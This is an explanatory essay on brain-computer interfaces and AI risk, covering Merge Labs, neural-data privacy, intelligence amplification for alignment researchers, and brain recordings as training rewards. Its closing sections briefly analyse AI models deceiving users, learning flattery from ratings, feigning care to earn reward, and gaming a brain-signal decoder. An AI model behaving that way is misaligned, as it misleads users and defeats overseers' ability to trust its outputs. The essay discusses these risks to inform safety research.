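In a later essay quoted by TechRadar, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly". He is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, a company named after the merge and announced on 15 January 2026. The other founders are the scientists Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives two figures for the company's first funding round, $252 million from Bloomberg and $250 million from TechCrunch. *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain-tech startup Merge Labs* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI was the largest single investor and that the round valued Merge at $850 million. OpenAI did not disclose its share when it announced the deal.

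The founders described their ultrasound method in interviews for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and they damage more tissue the deeper they go. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain, so one device might cover almost all of it. Norman puts the resolution at a hundred microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. If a cubic millimetre of brain holds roughly a hundred thousand neurons, a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide holds about a hundred, so the images would be much coarser than recordings from single cells.

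Ultrasound alone also detects neural activity indirectly. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) explains that the sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and reveal the speed and direction of blood flow, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Blood flow takes about a second to respond, whereas a neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Merge hopes to get a faster and more specific signal by equipping neurons with proteins that signal the cell's activity in a form ultrasound can detect.

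In *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, written before the launch, Buntz (2025) expected a "read-only" device that needed no implant. But the founders' first device might sit on the dura, the membrane that surrounds the brain beneath the skull, which would require surgery. Only a later version might work from outside the head. Shapiro says that ultrasound could alter brain activity as well as record it. The proteins would presumably require gene therapy. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

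Merge is still at the laboratory stage. It has 32 employees, according to Built In Vancouver's *Merge Labs*, and has advertised for one specialist to grow neurons in culture and another to study how the immune system reacts to engineered proteins. Bridge Neurotech, a rival with far less money, may be closer to a product. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge, which like Merge grew out of the non-profit Forest Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million and is enrolling volunteers for its first human study. Bridge plans a wearable ultrasound device that requires no surgery. Its study accepts healthy adults and also people with certain artificial skull implants, presumably because sound passes through the implants more easily than through bone.

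Blania told Core Memory that the work would "probably take many years". He said he became interested in brain interfaces while thinking about AGI arriving, possibly very soon. If AGI does come that soon and the work takes that long, the device will arrive after the AI it is meant to accompany.

### The stated reasons

In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI justifies the investment by saying it expects BCIs to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It reasons that technology becomes more useful each time people can express what they want more directly. Merge's stated mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Blania considers such an interface as important as AGI, because it would make AGI "meaningful to us" and widen people's experience of the world. Norman sees restoring lost functions and adding new ones as points on a continuum, so Merge would start with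 patients and later sell to everybody.

AI risk is not among the reasons given in OpenAI's announcement or the founders' interviews. The case for Merge is now medical in the short run and commercial in the long run, with enhancement as the larger ambition. Merge could be worth funding even if it did nothing to reduce AI risk, because a safe whole-brain interface would greatly help many patients. But counting it as an AI safety project requires the argument from Altman's 2017 essay, which has the gap described above. The commercial case also lacks detail. In October 2026, Infobae reported that Merge had not said publicly which clinical or commercial uses it planned.

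### OpenAI on both sides of the connection

Altman runs OpenAI, which invested in Merge, and he also co-founded Merge, "in a personal capacity" according to OpenAI. Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that he sits on Merge's board but owns no equity in it, according to his spokesperson. A court document from May 2026 weakly supports the claim that he has no equity. It listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара* does not include Merge among them. But the valuations date from the end of 2025, two weeks before the Merge deal became public.

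Altman can have a conflict of interest without owning shares in Merge, since he would gain influence and reputation if it succeeded. OpenAI's board strengthened its conflict policy after his brief dismissal in 2023 but never published the details, so outsiders cannot check how it handled the Merge investment. The company does sometimes refuse his proposals, such as one to put about $500 million into Helion, a fusion company in which he is a major shareholder. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its current and past conflict policies in a letter that discusses Helion but not Merge.

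OpenAI would have a conflict of interest even if Altman had nothing to do with Merge. It profits when people use AI more, because it sells access to it. Somebody will eventually have to judge whether a model is safe to connect to people's brains, and a company that has invested in both the model and the interface has a reason to say yes. If the public came to see merging as protection against AI, a developer could also defend building more dangerous systems by saying that it was funding the protection.

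OpenAI plans to work with Merge on AI models that could help interpret noisy brain signals, and few other companies could do this as well as OpenAI. But OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would hold the brain recordings, or whether it could train its own products on them. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* notes that Merge is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but in most American states only shareholders can enforce that duty, and OpenAI is a large shareholder in Merge.

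### Brain data in a mass market

About a hundred people in the world have received an implanted BCI, all in clinical trials. Shapiro wants Merge's technology to be "usable by as many people as possible". At that scale the recordings become a commodity. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) warns that a trade in neural data could change people's sense of autonomy and identity, and calls for action before the technology appears. Altman's trouble with the internet shows how this might happen. The feeds that held his attention relied only on indirect evidence, such as clicks, of what he found hard to resist. A feed with access to his brain activity might identify it faster, including things he would never have clicked on.

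Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, told WBUR (2024) that China is also investing heavily in brain interfaces and in ways to spy on brains or disable them, and that it regards the human brain as a domain of warfare.

Jack Rafferty (2021) presents the most extreme version of this worry in a *Journal of Futures Studies* paper that he first circulated in 2020. He calls BCIs an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The catastrophe he has in mind is a permanent worldwide totalitarian state.

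The argument starts from a weakness of past totalitarian governments, which wanted to control what people thought but could observe only what they said and did. People obeyed in public and disagreed in private, and sooner or later some of them, often officials or soldiers, acted on their disagreement. Foreign rivals could also defeat the regime or show its subjects that life was better elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so private dissent would be the main threat left.

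A BCI that reads well enough could expose that dissent before anybody acted on it. Rafferty is particularly concerned that governments could use BCIs to stimulate the brain as well as monitor it. They might punish a disloyal thought with fear or pain as it occurs, or reward a loyal one, until people no longer wanted to resist. If the regime also fitted the devices to its officials, its soldiers and the leader's possible successors, it would block the usual ways such governments soften or fall. The devices would make an existing tyranny much harder to end, even if they didn't help anyone take power.

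For this to work, the hardware would have to do far more than any present device. It would have to tell disloyalty from ordinary fear or irritation in people with strong reasons to hide it. Neuralink's software learns each user's patterns with their cooperation, which a dissident would withhold. The device would also have to change motives reliably and be cheap enough for billions of people, and the government would need control over its software. An implant would be hard to remove, but every citizen would need an operation. A headset would be easier to distribute, but people could easily take it off. Merge's approach might give a dissident the disadvantages of both, since the proteins would stay in the brain after the headset came off, and anyone with a suitable scanner might then be able to read them.

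An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk from BCIs depends on the hardware. Suppose a global totalitarian state has a 2% chance of arising, and BCIs would raise its chance of becoming permanent from 10% to 50%. If the chance that suitable devices exist and the regime can impose them on everyone is 5%, BCIs add 0.04 percentage points of existential risk (2% × 5% × 40%). If that chance is 50%, they add 0.4 points.

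There are good reasons to prefer the lower figure. Regulators could keep invasive devices out of the consumer market, although a determined dictator would overrule them. Mind-reading and mind control of this quality may also be harder to build than AGI, because researchers must experiment on living brains. In that case, very capable AI would come first, and a regime could use it to watch and manipulate people through cameras, phones and conversation, without brain interfaces. Rafferty writes in his abstract of a significant rise in risk in the near future, which seems too strong given what devices can do today. His concern about stimulation is still a good reason to be careful about which kinds of BCI spread first.

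Several governments have begun to protect neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2024 Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to cover neural data. Such laws work best against companies. They can require consent, limit sales and force the deletion of recordings, but a totalitarian government would repeal them. They can still help against Rafferty's scenario before such a government takes power, because it would inherit whatever databases and devices already exist. If a law had kept recordings on users' own devices, the government would have less to seize.

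Open designs could help for a similar reason. If a manufacturer publishes its circuits and software, outsiders can check where the data goes and whether the device can stimulate the brain. A device that only reads through passive electrodes can omit the stimulating circuitry. This safeguard is harder to apply to ultrasound, which must send energy into the brain even to produce an image. With enough power and suitable hardware, a software update might allow an ultrasound reader to stimulate the brain too, so inspectors would have to check the limits on its energy output as well as its code.

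## Brain implants to make researchers more capable

Some people who worry about AI risk want to make researchers more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. They call this human intelligence amplification, and a few of them see it as the main hope. They are much less hopeful about doing it with an implant.

### Why cleverer people might help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. They argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell whether a solution they believe in would work. Alchemists had the same problem and sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most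 sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first such mistake with a superintelligent AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose relying on AI systems to solve alignment, as many AI researchers hope to do. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would trust an enhanced person more, because people already share most of each other's basic motives. The researchers they have in mind would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, and would catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. They accept that such a group might try to seize power, so they want its members to start out visibly altruistic and to gain ability slowly.

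In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who writes online as tsvibt) aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. That is an IQ of 205, with 15 points per standard deviation. In a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion would score that high, so probably nobody alive does.

His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) applies Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best, so raising it would probably help. The argument is weaker than it looks, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. A better argument of his is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just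 as it takes more knowledge to operate on a patient helpfully than to cut one open. Enhancement might also improve how societies govern AI. If millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take risks with AI to find cures, and smarter AI developers might recognise the danger and stop.

Participants in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, disagreed about how much intelligence matters. One doubted that somebody with an IQ of 200 could control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Another answered that the person would only need to design a machine whose goals matched people's, because nobody would have to control such a machine. A third thought alignment was about as hard as other technical fields and mainly lacked time and money. If so, hiring more researchers of ordinary ability would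 be far cheaper than enhancing intelligence.

### The routes ranked above implants

Benson-Tilsen puts germline engineering first. Parents would have a child from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of that, about a third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should therefore produce a child with an IQ about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

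That would be an enormous gain, but it is less than half of his target of seven. It also depends on the correlation holding for genomes far outside the observed range. Biologists also cannot yet give an engineered cell the epigenetic state (the pattern of chemical marks that switches genes on and off) it needs to develop into a healthy child.

For adults, Benson-Tilsen considers editing genes in brain cells, which he optimistically estimates could add at most two or three standard deviations. He distrusts brain emulation, which would run a scanned brain as software, partly because an incomplete success could be a major step towards AGI. He dismisses BCIs in a single word, "weaksauce", in a list that also includes brain training and gut bacteria, but he takes devices that connect brain tissue to other brain tissue more seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares also look mainly to biotechnology, though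 they call its prospects very uncertain.

### What an implant would have to change

An implant for movement or speech carries out an intention the brain has already formed, but an implant for reasoning would have to improve the thinking that comes before the intention. Supplying information faster probably wouldn't achieve this. In *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), Benson-Tilsen suspects that sending text straight into the brain would be much like listening to an audiobook. He thinks the deeper problem is that nobody knows what a computer should do to neural signals to make them more useful for thought.

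He therefore suggests leaving out the computer and connecting one part of the brain to another. One electrode would detect when a neuron fired, a wire or radio link would carry the signal across the brain, and a second electrode would make neurons there fire too. The brain would have to learn to use the new link, as it does with its natural ones.

The idea comes from anatomy. Fast long-distance nerve fibres are thick, and the white matter they form fills about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. The large share in humans suggests that long connections matter for intelligence and that a lack of space limits them. Wires might take up less space than nerve fibres, though Benson-Tilsen hasn't confirmed this.

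Another version would connect brain regions that have little direct contact. For example, it could send signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in abstract thought, to the visual cortex. The brain might then use its strong ability to recognise patterns in images to find patterns in its own thinking.

Benson-Tilsen calls all this pure speculation and lists many ways it could fail. The adult brain may already have more long connections than it can use. Good reasoning may depend more on learned methods than on wiring. Electrodes are also crude substitutes for natural connections. They may be unable to stop a neuron from firing, and they don't carry the return signals that may help neurons learn.

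### Connections and damage

Benson-Tilsen's main objection to using implants soon is that they have far too few connections. Mount Sinai (2024), a New York hospital group, reports that one of its studies set a record in early 2024 by deploying about 4,000 electrodes made by Precision Neuroscience. The large version of Benson-Tilsen's proposal would need hundreds of times as many.

| What the figure describes | Connections | Source |
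|---|---|---|
| Record for a human study, early 2024 | About 4,000 | Mount Sinai |
| Current implants | Under 10,000 | Benson-Tilsen |
| New links between regions with little contact | Perhaps tens of thousands | Benson-Tilsen |
| Enough added wiring for a major effect on problem-solving | Probably over 1 million | Benson-Tilsen |
| Natural fibres joining the two halves of the brain | Over 200 million | Benson-Tilsen |

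Even a million connections may be too few, since they would add only half a per cent to the fibres that already join the two halves of the brain. New links between brain regions look more achievable, but the case for them depends on the hope that a few unusual connections would have a large effect.

Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections as the large version, and Benson-Tilsen thinks such a link will probably be feasible soon. He isn't sure it would make either person much better at hard philosophical problems.

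His other objection is tissue damage. He calls the number of neurons an electrode kills for each one it records the "butcher number", and says it is above one for current electrodes. In the 2022 essay, he gives losing 0.1% of cortical neurons as an example of damage that might be too much.

An implant that records *n* neurons would kill a fraction *b* × *n* / *N* of the neurons in the cortex, where *b* is the butcher number and *N* is the total number of cortical neurons, about 16 billion in humans. If an implant recorded a million neurons with a butcher number of one, the loss would be about 0.006%, well under the 0.1% limit. The loss would reach that limit if the butcher number were 16, or if the implant recorded ten million neurons with a butcher number of about 1.6.

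On these figures, a million connections might be tolerable even with electrodes only moderately less damaging than the worst. But the cell deaths would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the regions the implant was supposed to improve. If all the electrodes went into a tenth of the cortex, an overall loss of 0.1% would be a loss of 1% there. The calculation also leaves out bleeding, scarring and infection.

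Devices that lie on the brain's surface should kill fewer cells. Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain*, published in December 2025, describes one called BISC, which uses a single chip to link the brain wirelessly to a computer at a high data rate. But surface devices detect less detail, which may limit their use in Benson-Tilsen's scheme, since it works by connecting neurons. He doesn't know how to speed up progress on electrodes, and assumes that Neuralink is already working on them well enough. If he is right about Neuralink, a donor who wanted to reduce AI risk might add little by funding the same work.

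### Evidence from memory implants

Memory prostheses are the nearest thing yet to an implant that improves thinking. They act on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* describes how researchers build a mathematical model of the way activity in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, normally leads to activity in the next, CA1. The implant then stimulates the tissue in the pattern the model predicts, partly replacing the function of the damaged circuit. The method improved memory in rodents and monkeys before researchers tried it in people.

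The first human trial tested eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury on a delayed match-to-sample task, in which a person sees an item and, after a delay, has to pick it out from several. The 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* reports that stimulation based on a model of each patient's brain improved performance by about 35%. According to the review, nobody has established whether the effect holds in larger groups or on other tasks.

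This is evidence that an electrical device can improve a mental ability, but it is weak evidence that one would help healthy researchers. A patient's score could rise by 35%, from 60% correct to 81%, but somebody who already gets 95% right has no room for a similar gain. Remembering a picture for a short time is also very different from noticing a flaw in an alignment proposal.

Other research suggests that stimulation works best when the brain is performing poorly. *Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which Ezzyat and colleagues trained software to recognise when a patient's brain was failing to store information. Stimulating the side of the temporal lobe only at those moments improved recall more consistently than stimulation that ignored the brain's state. Preventing these lapses could make somebody more reliable without improving their best thinking, and the alignment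 argument depends on that improvement. Benson-Tilsen has the same doubt about magnetic stimulation, which he thinks might remove inhibitions without raising the limit on a person's insight. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current work on memory devices "still largely exploratory".

### Whether the years add up

Implants have a clear advantage over germline engineering because they work on adults. In January 2026, Benson-Tilsen estimated in a reply to readers of *HIA and X-risk part 2* that strong germline enhancement could be technically ready in five or ten years, given perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. The children would then have to grow up, which puts the first enhanced researchers in the 2050s. He accepts that implants could in theory be much faster.

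Going from ten thousand connections to a million would take between six and seven doublings. If the number doubled every two years, an implant could have a million by about 2039. If trials in healthy people then took five years, and recipients needed another three to adapt and learn the field, they might start useful work around 2047. These assumptions are optimistic. Neuralink implanted its first patient eight years after its founding. If connections doubled only every six years, roughly as often as implants' output in bits per second has doubled, a million would not be available until the 2060s.

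All of these dates are far too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right. *Biological superintelligence* suggests that AI weaker than AGI could speed up the science enough for enhanced brains to arrive before AGI. That is possible, but the same AI would speed up AI research, which needs no surgical trials. A commenter on the proposal thought good implants were unlikely to come before AGI.

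The usual reply is that some work should prepare for long timelines, because nobody knows that the short ones are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some support for this, since its forecasts imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On those figures, making enhancement available in 2050 instead of 2065 has a 20% chance of changing whether it arrives before AGI. Giving the panel's forecasts only a quarter of the weight, and the early forecasts the rest, reduces that to 5%. Even a small chance of preventing extinction can be worth funding, but this figure still has to be multiplied by the chance that an implant improves reasoning at all.

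Supporters also argue that work on brain implants takes little talent away from alignment research, because most people who can design electrodes or culture cells wouldn't otherwise be working on alignment. The argument is less convincing for money, since a donor could fund either field.

### Speeding up both sides

Even enhancement that arrived in time might make things worse. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. A treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate would have been in time without enhancement, but would now be five years late. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than 1.5 times as much as AI development.

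In part 2 of his essay, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to expect the opposite, though he doesn't believe all of them. AI development offers money and status, and its researchers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works. Alignment researchers get less useful feedback, because the hardest problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Their work may also depend more on patience and wisdom, which enhancement aimed at IQ might not improve. He compares the risk to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without the self-control. Restricting enhancement to people who would use it well might help, but he considers that mostly infeasible and ethically fraught.

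He hopes smarter people would see the danger and refuse to build AGI. A reader replied that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. An IQ of 145 is only three standard deviations above the mean, so this is weak evidence about how people seven standard deviations above it would act. The objection is stronger against implants, which might give much smaller gains.

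One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal raised a problem specific to implants. If engineers could connect neurons to silicon that greatly improved thinking, they could use the same silicon to build a superintelligence directly. Benson-Tilsen's wiring largely avoids this because it only carries signals between parts of the brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI race has to stop first. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a six-year race against the AI industry, and say the researchers would need a significant number of years, or decades, to work on alignment. A pause would provide that time and stop most, but not all, enhanced people from working to advance AI instead. Regulators can find a large data centre, but Benson-Tilsen points out that theoretical AI research needs only ordinary computers and conversation, and he expects it to gain most from extra intelligence.

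A long pause would also remove the implant's main advantage. If the pause lasted into the 2050s, children born through germline engineering could grow up in time to help, and Benson-Tilsen expects more from them than from implants. On the generous timetable above, implants would be the better choice only if the pause ended in the late 2040s, after the first recipients had started work but before those children were old enough to contribute.

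## Brain recordings as data for aligning AI

Developers already train AI systems on people's judgements. The most modest proposal for using BCIs to reduce AI risk is to record people's brain activity while they make these judgements and train on that too. The steps in this proposal are specific enough to check individually, unlike those in proposals for merging with AI.

Supporters of using brain recordings to align AI point out that a rating leaves out most of what a person thinks. Someone who gives an answer four stars out of five may have admired the argument, disliked the tone and doubted one of the facts. Donoso (2026) generalises this in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that brain activity must contain more than behaviour does because everything people deliberately write or do begins as brain activity. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, and the paper is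 theoretical. The principle is reasonable for the brain itself, but developers would only have a recording, which misses most of the activity and may contain less about a judgement than the person's own words.

### From a reaction to a reward

AI companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, software learns to predict the ratings, and training makes the model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. Donoso would add a brain recording to the rating session.

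In each session, a person reads and judges an answer while a device records their brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is cheap and fast but blurred. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen throughout the brain in much finer spatial detail, but it is slow and expensive, and the person has to lie still inside a scanner. Both signals are noisy, so researchers usually record each person for a long time. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) recommends at least tens of hours per person and ideally hundreds.

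A decoder then turns the recording into a score. Engineers train it on recordings for which they already know the person's reaction, usually because the person reported it. Brains differ, so a decoder trained on some people may work badly on others unless engineers adjust it. A decoder trained on ratings also learns to reproduce those ratings, so its scores miss whatever the ratings leave out.

Donoso hopes to avoid this limit by reading from regions that neuroscientists associate with value. One is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, whose activity varies with how much a person values many kinds of goods. But a single region may take part in several mental processes, so activity there does not prove that the person is valuing anything.

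Finally, the score trains the model. In Donoso's formula, training favours answers for which this total is high:

*r* + *αB* − *βK*

Here *r* is the predicted rating, *B* is the score from the brain, and *K* measures how much more likely the model is to give this answer than it was before this stage of training. Developers choose *α* and *β* to set how much *B* and *K* count.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *K* is the same for two answers. The first has a rating of 0.8 and a brain score of 0.2, for a total of 0.9 before subtracting the last term. The second has a rating of 0.7 and a brain score of 0.6, for a total of 1.0, so training favours it although people rated it lower. This is an improvement if the brain score reflects a doubt that readers did not express, but a mistake if it reflects boredom.

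A model in training produces far more answers than people can read, so additional software has to predict the brain score for most of them. The reward is then a prediction of what a decoder would infer from a noisy brain recording. If only a few people took part, the software may also learn their quirks rather than how people react in general.

Donoso expects EEG to add only slightly to the cost of a rating session, but a developer could spend that money on more ratings instead. If EEG made each session 20% more expensive, the recordings would have to be more useful than a 20% increase in the number of ratings.

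### What people have proposed to record

In 2021, Long suggested adding brain data to three existing alignment methods, drawing mostly on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The first method trains an AI to imitate people. Developers would train it to imitate part of a person's brain recording as well as their words, hoping that it would reach the same sentences by similar thinking. In the second, a person judges a debate between AI systems, and a recording of the judge's brain would add detail to a yes-or-no verdict. The third infers people's values from their behaviour. Many sets of values could explain the same behaviour, and brain data might rule some of them out.

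A reader of Long's post suggested that a BCI could score an answer separately for approval, humour, disgust and a dozen other reactions, which nobody could do simultaneously by introspection. The reader also noted that the relevant regions are rather deep in the brain, and wondered whether skin conductance or facial expressions might be better sources. Long was unsure that brain data would work better than asking people for ratings on a ten-point scale.

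Mineault and colleagues, most of them neuroscientists, focus on information that is hard to get without brain recordings. Their examples include moral judgements, the reflexes drivers use to avoid accidents, the steps in a long chain of reasoning, and hidden states such as malice or sycophancy. In one of their schemes, an AI would first generate "brain tokens" that predict the brain activity of someone working on the problem, and then use those tokens to write its answer.

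Tom Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* examines whether BCIs could help people oversee AI in real time and intervene faster if very advanced AI arrives within about five years. The project aims to produce a research roadmap. A BCI might detect a supervisor's alarm before the supervisor could press a stop button. That would probably save a second or two, which would help with a robot arm but much less with an AI that had spent a week on a plan its supervisor could not follow.

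*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the most ambitious ideas, which came from a two-hour brainstorm by 16 researchers. One was to give BCIs to much of humanity, measure people's well-being and use the result to align AI. Another was to let an AI test people's reactions to hypothetical actions. The participants sorted their ideas into six groups and ranked them. The approaches they expected to help alignment most were also the ones they thought slowest and least feasible. These rankings were quick impressions, and the organisers ranked the groups by cost because nobody volunteered to. The pattern is still plausible, because an approach that works with today's headsets can't require much of them.

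### How much a recording can add

Hubinger proposed a simple comparison: how much meaningful data does a person produce in half an hour with a BCI, and how much at a keyboard? Mineault and colleagues came close to answering this. They argue that brain data is worth collecting at scale only if it reveals something that behaviour cannot, or if it provides more bits per dollar. For comparison they use the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour. Their survey of published results includes these rates:

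| Recording method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| fMRI | Text | 7.0 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.3 |
| EEG with flickering targets | Free spelling | 16.9 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.09 |
| Near-infrared headset | One of three classes | 0.08 |

The highest rate is misleading because the EEG detects only which of several targets, each flickering at a different speed, the user is looking at. This works well for spelling but reveals little about the user's opinions. Ordinary EEG, the cheapest method, is much slower than a keyboard. Implants are nearly as fast as one, but few people would have brain surgery to rate chatbots. Functional ultrasound, which Merge Labs is developing, might improve a great deal, because the result in the table comes from a very small part of the brain.

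So brain data is unlikely to become cheaper than behavioural data soon, and the case for it depends on revealing something that behaviour cannot. Even then, asking people better questions may reveal the same information. In one method that Mineault and colleagues describe, which needs no brain recordings, people judge which pictures are most alike, and researchers use the answers to retrain a vision model. The retrained models organised images more as people do, learned better from a few examples and coped better with unfamiliar data.

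### What the experiments found

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated images to ten healthy young adults wearing 64-electrode EEG caps. Each person judged 130 images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the best decoder predicted these judgments with 81% accuracy. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model critiqued the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator produced a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%. With the weakest of the seven generators, it rose from 3% to 28%.

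Those are big gains, but they are measured against the first image, so they include whatever the extra attempts would have achieved without a brain signal. Suppose each new attempt had the same 65% chance of success and the user pressed a button on seeing a good image. The user would be satisfied within two attempts 88% of the time and within three 96% of the time. The system mainly uses the EEG to decide when to stop, which is valuable for somebody who cannot press a button. Zhang and colleagues trained only the decoder, so the EEG never changed the image generator.

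Their accuracy figure also means that one reading conveys little information. A choice between two equally likely buttons conveys one bit. A decoder that is right with probability *p*, and errs equally often in both directions, conveys 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits about that choice, which is about 0.3 when *p* is 0.81. The reading would still be useful if it revealed something the button did not, but the experiment measured only how well it predicted the button. Zhang and colleagues also discarded trials in which people changed their verdict on a second look. That made the decoder's task clearer, but a brain signal might have added most in those hesitant judgements.

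*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used brain signals to train a model to control a simulated robot arm. The signal was the error-related potential, an involuntary EEG response that appears when somebody notices a mistake. The recordings came from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a robot make mistakes. A decoder estimated the probability of an error response, and the arm received a higher reward when that probability was low. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles such as a lemon and a bottle.

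In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for collisions never succeeded in that period, while one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded 54% of the time. The decoders were only 70 to 90% accurate for most people, so the experiment suggests that an unreliable brain signal can still help an arm learn, though results varied widely from run to run. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning on a similar task, but success rates were higher than with the simple reward only "at times", depending on how heavily the brain signal was weighted.

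However, nobody was watching Kim's simulated arm. The simulation presumably had to detect the arm's error before it could replay an error response at the right moment. If so, the experiment shows that a learner can cope with noise typical of EEG, but not that people's brains supplied preferences the programmers could not write down.

Research on sound and language has gone further in changing the models themselves. Mineault and colleagues describe how Moussa and colleagues retrained three families of speech models to match fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models became better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as identifying sentence types. Donoso notes that eight participants were enough for this. But *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* reports that earlier studies of this kind tested between one and four tasks and found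 "at best, modest performance gains". It adds that retraining on a small set of brain data may distort what a model has learned.

In the experiment closest to AI safety, researchers retrained large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little data. As of late 2024, they knew of no clear demonstration that brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. The later experiments on images and robot arms do not show such an improvement either.

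### Whether an AI lacks knowledge of what people value

Language models have learned from a huge number of people explaining what they want, resent and regret. A chatbot can explain why somebody would object to being deceived for their own good, so if it deceives its user, ignorance is probably not the reason. A con artist also understands what his victims want and uses that understanding against them. More data about human values might therefore make an AI better informed without making it safer.

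The best reply is that a reward provides information but also changes what training encourages a model to do. For example, people tend to rate flattering answers highly, so ratings can teach a model to flatter. If a brain recording showed that readers were pleased but unconvinced, developers could choose a better reward. This would help in the many cases where the present reward is wrong.

Brain recordings would not show whether the model has adopted the goal behind the reward. A model might score well because it cares about people, or because it has learned that appearing to care earns a high score. Its answers and the reader's brain activity could be identical in both cases.

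Long's imitation proposal and the brain tokens are meant to address this problem by training the model's thinking as well as its answers. If the steps inside an AI resembled human reasoning, people might have more reason to expect human motives behind them. But the experiments so far have matched models to how people hear words and see pictures, which is far from matching motives. People also scheme, and Mineault and colleagues accept that copying a human brain would copy its vices, so they want to imitate only selected features. That would require knowing which features make people behave well.

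### Fooling the decoder, or the person

A model trained to earn high ratings may find answers that get high ratings without deserving them, and it can do the same with a decoder. Training would search a huge number of possible answers for those with the highest predicted brain scores, and some would score highly only because the predictor was wrong. The *βK* term in Donoso's formula limits this by penalising large changes in the model, but it penalises useful changes too.

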